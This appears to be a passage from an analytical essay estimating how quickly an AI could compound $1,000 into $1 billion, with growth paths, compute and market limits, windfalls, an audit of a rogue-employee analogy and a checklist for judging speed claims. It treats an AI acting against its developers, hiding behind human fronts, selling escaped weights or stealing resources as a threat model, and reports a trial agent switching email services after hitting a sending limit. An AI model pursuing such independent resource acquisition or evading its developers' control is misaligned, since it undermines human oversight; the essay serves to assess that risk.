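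| $1 billion in a month | 274,000 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| $500 million in a day | 4.2 million | 26% | 10% |

The shares are higher if the AI rents newer chips, because the world's stock is measured in H100s and each newer chip counts as more than one. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. An AI that needed 4.2 million of these chips would be using a quarter of the world's computing power.

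The monthly figure is large but not impossible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire fleet was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s in 2025, so the AI would be renting about a sixth as much. The daily figure is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined at the end of that year.

Most chips are also already in use. Epoch AI's ownership data show that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of these companies rent chips to others, but an AI would have to outbid their existing customers. According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

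Suppose that 1% of the stock, about 420,000 chips, is available to rent at $5 an hour each. The AI can then spend at most $50 million a day. If R is 2 and each cycle lasts a day, its money doubles daily for about 16 days, then grows by $50 million a day. It reaches $1 billion after about 35 days instead of 20, so a shortage of chips delays even this extreme plan by only about two weeks. Finding enough customers would be harder. Without the shortage, customers would have to pay $1 billion for the last day's work, enough to buy 1.7 million projects at the Remote Labor Index's average price.

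### Moving to new lines of business

An AI can move into new businesses. When it runs out of writing jobs, it can make videos, and when it runs out of video work, it can sell software. If each new business starts with high returns, the exponent for the AI as a whole could stay close to 1 even though demand in each business is limited.

An AI that already has some money can test new ideas cheaply. Adding the average loss in the Andon Labs trial to Bottleneck Labs' compute costs gives about $600 per attempt, so an AI with $1 million could try more than 160 businesses with a tenth of its money. A single line of business can also earn a lot, as it did for Medvi, the online drug seller, which made more than $70 million in profit from one.

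To keep growing at a constant rate, the AI has to double the total amount it can invest at the same return every time its stake doubles. If each line of business can absorb $1 million, the AI needs 1,000 of them to invest $1 billion, and it has to open 500 of those during the last doubling, which takes 18 days on the one-year schedule. If each line is instead ten times larger than the last, starting with one that absorbs $10,000, the AI needs to move only five times and has about two months to find each new line. But the last line has to absorb $1 billion at the same return that the first offered on $10,000.

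Short searches for a new line of business cause little delay. On the one-year schedule, an AI that has invested the full $1 million its current line can absorb still earns about $38,000 a day. If it needs two weeks to find the next line, it loses about three days of growth. If it needs six months, it has about $8 million by then instead of $1 billion.

The Upwork data suggest how much room an AI would have to grow on one marketplace. Content writing was 1.27% of posts in the first half of 2026, so an AI that did all of that work and then expanded into every other category would find 79 times as many posts. That is enough for its earnings to double about six more times, if the average job is worth the same. New kinds of work appear slowly by comparison. Chin and colleagues found that the variety of tasks in AI-related posts, measured by how widely the posts are spread across tasks, grew by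 45% between early 2023 and late 2025.

Renaissance has had to keep finding new opportunities for decades. Some of its early profits came from a 15-minute gap between the closing times of two related markets, but such gaps disappeared as more traders learned to look for them. By 2013 the firm had about 90 people with doctorates and 10,000 processors searching for patterns too weak for others to notice. When it expanded into shares in the 1990s, the system took four years to get working, though it later produced most of Medallion's profits. If each of an AI's five moves took four years, all five would take 20 years, or about five months if the AI worked 50 times faster.

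## Putting the estimate together: paths of weeks, months and years

A full estimate has to combine how much a dollar earns, how long that money takes to come back, how much the AI reinvests, how much it loses, and how much money its markets can absorb. Depending on the assumptions, the million-fold increase from $1,000 to $1 billion takes 28 days, 150 days or five years.

### Three sets of assumptions

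In all three paths, the AI starts with $1,000, spends its whole stake in every cycle and reinvests all its profit. It pays no fees, taxes or fixed costs, never has a losing cycle, and earns the same R however much it spends. The paths differ only in R and cycle length.

| | Weeks | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.64 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Profit margin | 39% | 75% | 20% |
| Cycle | 1 day | 15 days | 30 days |
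| Cycles needed | 28 | 10 | 62 |
| Doubling time | 1.4 days | 7.5 days | 93 days |
| Spending in the last cycle | $610 million | $250 million | $800 million |
| Final sales as a yearly rate | $365 billion | $24 billion | $12 billion |
| Total time | 28 days | 150 days | 5.1 years |

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Weeks | Months | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
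| Starts with $10,000 | 23 days | 125 days | 4.2 years |
| Reinvests half the profit | 50 days | 226 days | 9.6 years |
| Waits 14 more days for payment | 420 days | 289 days | 7.5 years |
| Pays a 20% fee on revenue | 51 days | 178 days | never |
| Pays $300 a month in fixed costs | 28 days | 150 days | runs out of money in 8 months |
| Profit grows as the stake to the power 0.9 | 53 days | 230 days | 10.3 years |

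Halving the profit on each dollar spent has the same effect as reinvesting only half the profit. The weeks path is the most sensitive to delays, and becomes slower than the months path if customers take two weeks to pay. The years path can still work with a delay, but a 20% fee would wipe out its thin margin.

The risk of ruin is also higher on the longer paths. If the AI has a 5% chance of losing everything in each 30-day period, its chance of reaching $1 billion is 95% on the weeks path, 77% on the months path and 4% on the years path.

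### Weeks: 64% a day

The margin on the weeks path is ordinary. American software companies keep about 33% of their revenue after tax, and an AI selling something cheap to produce might keep more. The hard part is finding 64% more paying work each day than the day before. The AI sells $1,638 of work on the first day, $139,000 on the tenth and $1 billion on the 28th.

Upwork (2026) reports that clients spent $914 million on its marketplace between July and September 2026, or about $10 million a day. The AI's daily sales would pass that amount on day 19 and reach 100 times that amount on day 28, nearly matching Alphabet's. On day 28 the AI would also need about 5 million chips, roughly an eighth of the estimated world stock.

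Current payment systems support a one-day cycle only for small automated purchases in stablecoins. With the three-day wait for card payments, the path would take 112 days.

More capable AI would help most with finding customers. In Bottleneck Labs' three-day trial of seven models, the agents sent 2,797 emails and made no sales. One agent reached its email provider's sending limit and subscribed to a second service, which blocked it after 113 more messages. A better agent would write more convincing emails, but it would still face the limits that email providers put on new senders.

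Agents would also have to stop waiting for people. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times during the 77-hour Andon Labs trial. If one such request delays each cycle by a day, the path takes 56 days. This may be the easiest of the problems to solve, since in the same trial Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a person.

Even a far more capable AI would need customers to notice its offer, decide to buy and pay, all within a day, while its sales grew from those of a market stall to those of Alphabet. The last week of this path is therefore much less plausible than the first.

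### Months: quadrupling every 15 days

The months path uses the earlier example of a one-day job that costs $150 and pays $600 two weeks later, a realistic delay on Fiverr or Upwork. In August 2026, Upwork launched a connection that lets freelancers send proposals and finished work from inside AI tools, which has made it easier to apply for many jobs at once.

But an R of 4 requires clients to accept every job. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5's R was only 0.63 at its spending limit. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples of the model's work (a ring design, an animated advertisement and a floor plan with renders) and judges that a client would accept none of them as finished. Newer models also fall short on office work. Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an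 employee.

R would have to rise 6.3-fold to reach 4. If the compute needed per job falls sixfold a year and clients keep paying $600, that takes about a year, even if the acceptance rate doesn't improve. An agent that could also turn down most of the projects it would fail might start at an R of 1.7 and reach 4 in about six months. Both estimates leave out the cost of finding clients and assume that rivals with the same models don't push prices down.

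The AI would also need buyers for about 1.7 million projects in the last 15 days, worth seven times what Upwork's clients spend in that time. It could sell elsewhere, but few companies have ever grown nearly this fast. Walker (2025), in *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years*, describes the growth of Cursor, an AI coding editor, as without precedent among start-ups. On the months path, the AI's yearly rate of sales would grow from $1 million to $1 billion in 75 days.

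The video company Higgsfield reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in 18 months, six months faster than Cursor, the previous record holder, according to ClawBeat's *Higgsfield Hit $1B in Annualized Revenue in 18 Months* (2026). The months path is still several times faster than either company.

### Years: 25% a month

The years path requires much less. Many businesses have a 20% margin, and a 30-day cycle leaves time for the work, the client's review and the payout. The growth also has precedents. If the AI's sales doubled every 93 days, its annual run rate would rise from $1 million to $1 billion in about two and a half years, six months longer than Cursor took. Cognition (2026), which makes the coding agent Devin, reached a $1 billion run rate 32 months after it started.

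Those companies show that customers can increase their spending this fast. But they had investors, so they are poor evidence that an AI could pay for such growth out of its own profits.

Among agents that had to find their own customers, Fable 5.2 had the highest R, at 0.41 before counting compute, which would have to triple. Cheaper compute wouldn't help these agents much, because much of the spending went on advertising. When projects are supplied, as in the Remote Labor Index, R has to double from 0.63, which would take about five months if compute per job fell sixfold a year.

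The AI would then have to defend its margin for five years while rivals used better and cheaper models each year. If competition holds R at 1.1, the path takes 12 years, and at 1.05 it takes 23. But the AI could also improve, and if that raised R to 1.5, the path would take 2.8 years. A five-year estimate that assumes today's AI throughout is therefore likely to be wrong, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

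### A path in stages

No single business is likely to offer the same return on $1,000 as on $500 million, so a more realistic estimate divides the path into stages, each with its own doubling time.

Suppose the AI starts with freelance jobs, moves to selling software online, and finally runs a large company with long contracts. The AI's money grows a hundredfold in each stage, which takes 6.6 doublings.

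| Stage | Doubling time | Assumptions that would give it | Time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $100,000 | 10 days | R = 4, 20-day cycle | 66 days | 4% |
| $100,000 to $10 million | 40 days | R = 1.68, 30-day cycle | 266 days | 17% |
| $10 million to $1 billion | 180 days | R = 1.26, 60-day cycle | 1,196 days | 78% |

The total is 4.2 years. The first two-thirds of the AI's doublings take 11 months, and the rest take more than three years. Someone who extrapolated from the average pace of those 11 months would expect the AI to reach $1 billion in another five and a half months.

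Making the freelance stage twice as fast saves only 33 days, whereas making the large company grow twice as fast saves 20 months. Most discussion of whether an AI could earn its own living concerns the first few thousand dollars. An AI that fails at that stage can't reach the later ones, but the stage has very little effect on how long a successful AI takes to make billions.

The total time is the sum of the times for each stage. Averaging the stages' growth rates gives a much shorter answer, because the fast early growth dominates the average. The three rates here are 6.9%, 1.7% and 0.4% a day (compounded continuously), which average 3.0%. At that average rate, the million-fold increase would take 15 months instead of 4.2 years.

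Growth at real companies suggests that the doubling time for the last stage could be shorter than 180 days. Fortune (2025) reported that Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI builds apps, had doubled its annual recurring revenue to $200 million in four months. At that pace, the last stage would take 2.2 years and the whole path 3.1 years. Cursor grew faster. Its run rate rose from $100 million to $2 billion in 13 months, according to Silicon Canals, which means it doubled about every 92 days. At that pace, the whole path would take about 2.6 years.

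These figures are revenue run rates, though, not profits, so an AI's stake could grow more slowly than its sales. The $2 billion figure for Cursor was also unaudited and came from an unnamed person familiar with the business.

Medvi, the online drug seller, turned $20,000 into more than $70 million of accumulated profit in 19 months. The same increase takes about 26 months on the staged path, so the assumed doubling times are not unusually slow for a very successful business. They are still fast for an AI that has to run the business without people. The path also allows no time for finding and setting up each new business. Adding six months without growth at each of the two changes of business would lengthen the path to 5.2 years.

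### What a windfall is worth

An AI might also receive a large sum all at once, from an investor, a gift or the sale of something valuable. Every thousand-fold increase in its money removes ten doublings and saves about two and a half years on the years path.

The same sum saves the AI much less time once it is rich. The table shows how much time $1 million would save on the years path, depending on when the money arrives.

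| Stake before the $1 million arrives | Doublings removed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| $100,000 | 3.5 | 11 months |
| $1 million | 1 | 3 months |
| $100 million | 0.01 | 1 day |

If growth slows along the way, an early windfall removes a smaller share of the time than of the doublings. On the staged path, starting with $1 million also removes ten doublings, but they are the quick ones, so it saves only about 200 days out of 4.2 years. A jump from $1 million to $1 billion would remove just as many doublings and save 3.6 years.

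Early money can still decide whether the AI survives. ClawBeat reports that Higgsfield spent more than $10 million of its $16 million in seed funding before it found a product that sold. A company with $1,000 could not have paid for that search, which took more than 10,000 times that amount. The seed funding also put Higgsfield about 14 doublings ahead of such a company, and the 18 months in which Higgsfield reached its $1 billion run rate don't seem to include the search.

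Investors can supply even the full billion. Shen (2026) reports in *VCs are minting decacorns at a record pace* that the average time from launch to a $10 billion valuation has fallen by nearly half, and that some start-ups get there overnight. A company that sells new shares worth a tenth of that valuation raises about $1 billion in cash. But investors usually ask who owns and runs a company. An AI acting against its developers' wishes would have to hide behind people willing to answer that question, or find investors who don't ask it.

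An estimate that includes a windfall needs both its size and its probability. Suppose an AI on the years path has a 20% chance each year of receiving enough to reach $1 billion immediately. Ignoring the risk of ruin, it would have an even chance of reaching $1 billion within 3.1 years, compared with 5.1 years from earnings alone. Nobody has good evidence for a figure like 20%, so it is better to give the time without a windfall first, then show how much a windfall would change it.

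### Auditing the rogue employee

Xu and Shulman's example of the rogue employee is a good one to check because it is short and gives all its numbers. An employee with $100 million is supposed to catch up with a $1 trillion hedge fund in 13 years by growing the money at twice the fund's yearly rate.

The time to catch up depends on how fast one fortune grows relative to the other:

years = log(fund's money ÷ employee's money) ÷ log((1 + employee's growth) ÷ (1 + fund's growth))

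Catching up takes 13.3 doublings of the employee's money relative to the fund's, so the 13-year figure is based on one such doubling a year. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Fund's yearly growth | Employee's yearly growth | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 198 |
| 10% | 20% | 106 |
| 20% | 40% | 60 |
| 100% | 200% | 23 |
| 5% | 110% | 13 |

Growing the employee's money at twice the fund's percentage rate can never produce the 13-year figure, however high the rate. Even if the fund grows 100% a year and the employee's money grows 200%, the fund doubles while the employee's money triples, so the ratio of the employee's money to the fund's grows only 1.5-fold a year.

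If the fund grows at 5% a year, the employee would need a return of 110% a year to catch up in 13 years, well above the 66% that the Medallion fund averaged before fees. The employee would also have to sustain that return until the money reached $1.9 trillion, whereas Medallion's owners capped it at about $10 billion.

The slow reading also implies implausibly large sums. After 198 years, a $1 trillion fund growing at 5% a year and a $100 million fund growing at 10% would each hold about $16 quadrillion, some 200 times the $78 trillion that Guo and Liu found absurd for Medallion. Returns would have to fall long before then. Catching up with a trillion-dollar fund is also a much harder goal than making $1 billion, which takes only 3.3 doublings from $100 million, or 24 years at 10% a year.

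Xu and Shulman use the 13-year example to show how weak the employee looks if one counts only money, not as a forecast. They then argue that counting only money is a mistake, because someone who knows the fund's secret trading strategies has taken a large part of what makes it valuable, perhaps closer to 10% of its wealth than to 0.01%.

That knowledge is a windfall in the sense used here. Going from 0.01% to 10% is a thousand-fold increase, which removes ten of the 13.3 doublings. The time to catch up falls from 13 years to 3.3 if the ratio doubles every year, and from 198 years to about 50 at growth rates of 5% and 10%.

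This is a good reply, but the employee still has to turn the knowledge into money. A rival fund would pay less if it suspected that other funds had bought the same strategies, and the employee would need capital to trade on them alone. An escaped AI trying to sell its weights would face similar problems, and a buyer might not dare to use them.

In the comments, Hoagy, the reader who questioned the 13 years, points out that an investment firm can grow much faster by attracting other people's money than by earning returns on its own, and gives the asset manager BlackRock as an example. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, rejects the assumption that an AI could gain resources only slowly, by reinvesting, because it might also steal them or influence the people who control them. Both objections describe ways to skip doublings, and neither changes how long an AI would need if it had to earn the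 money.

### A checklist for claims about speed

1. Find out whether the claim is about money the AI can spend, revenue or a valuation.
2. Count the doublings between the first sum and the last, and divide the time by that number. Medvi's accumulated profit doubled about every 48 days and Cursor's revenue about every 73, so a claim of ten days needs an explanation.
3. Measure the cycle up to the day the AI can spend the money again, then work out what R the claim requires.
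4. Check that R includes compute, failed attempts, fees and the cost of finding customers, and that fixed costs don't exceed the profit on the starting sum.
5. Look for returns that somebody has earned on a sum close to the final one.
6. Work out how much the AI would have to sell in the last cycle, who would buy it, and how many chips it would need.
7. Ask for the chance of success as well as the time, and how many others tried the same thing and failed.
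8. Take out any investment, gift or one-off sale and see how long the rest would take.
9. Halve and double each assumption in turn. The one that changes the answer most is the one to check first.
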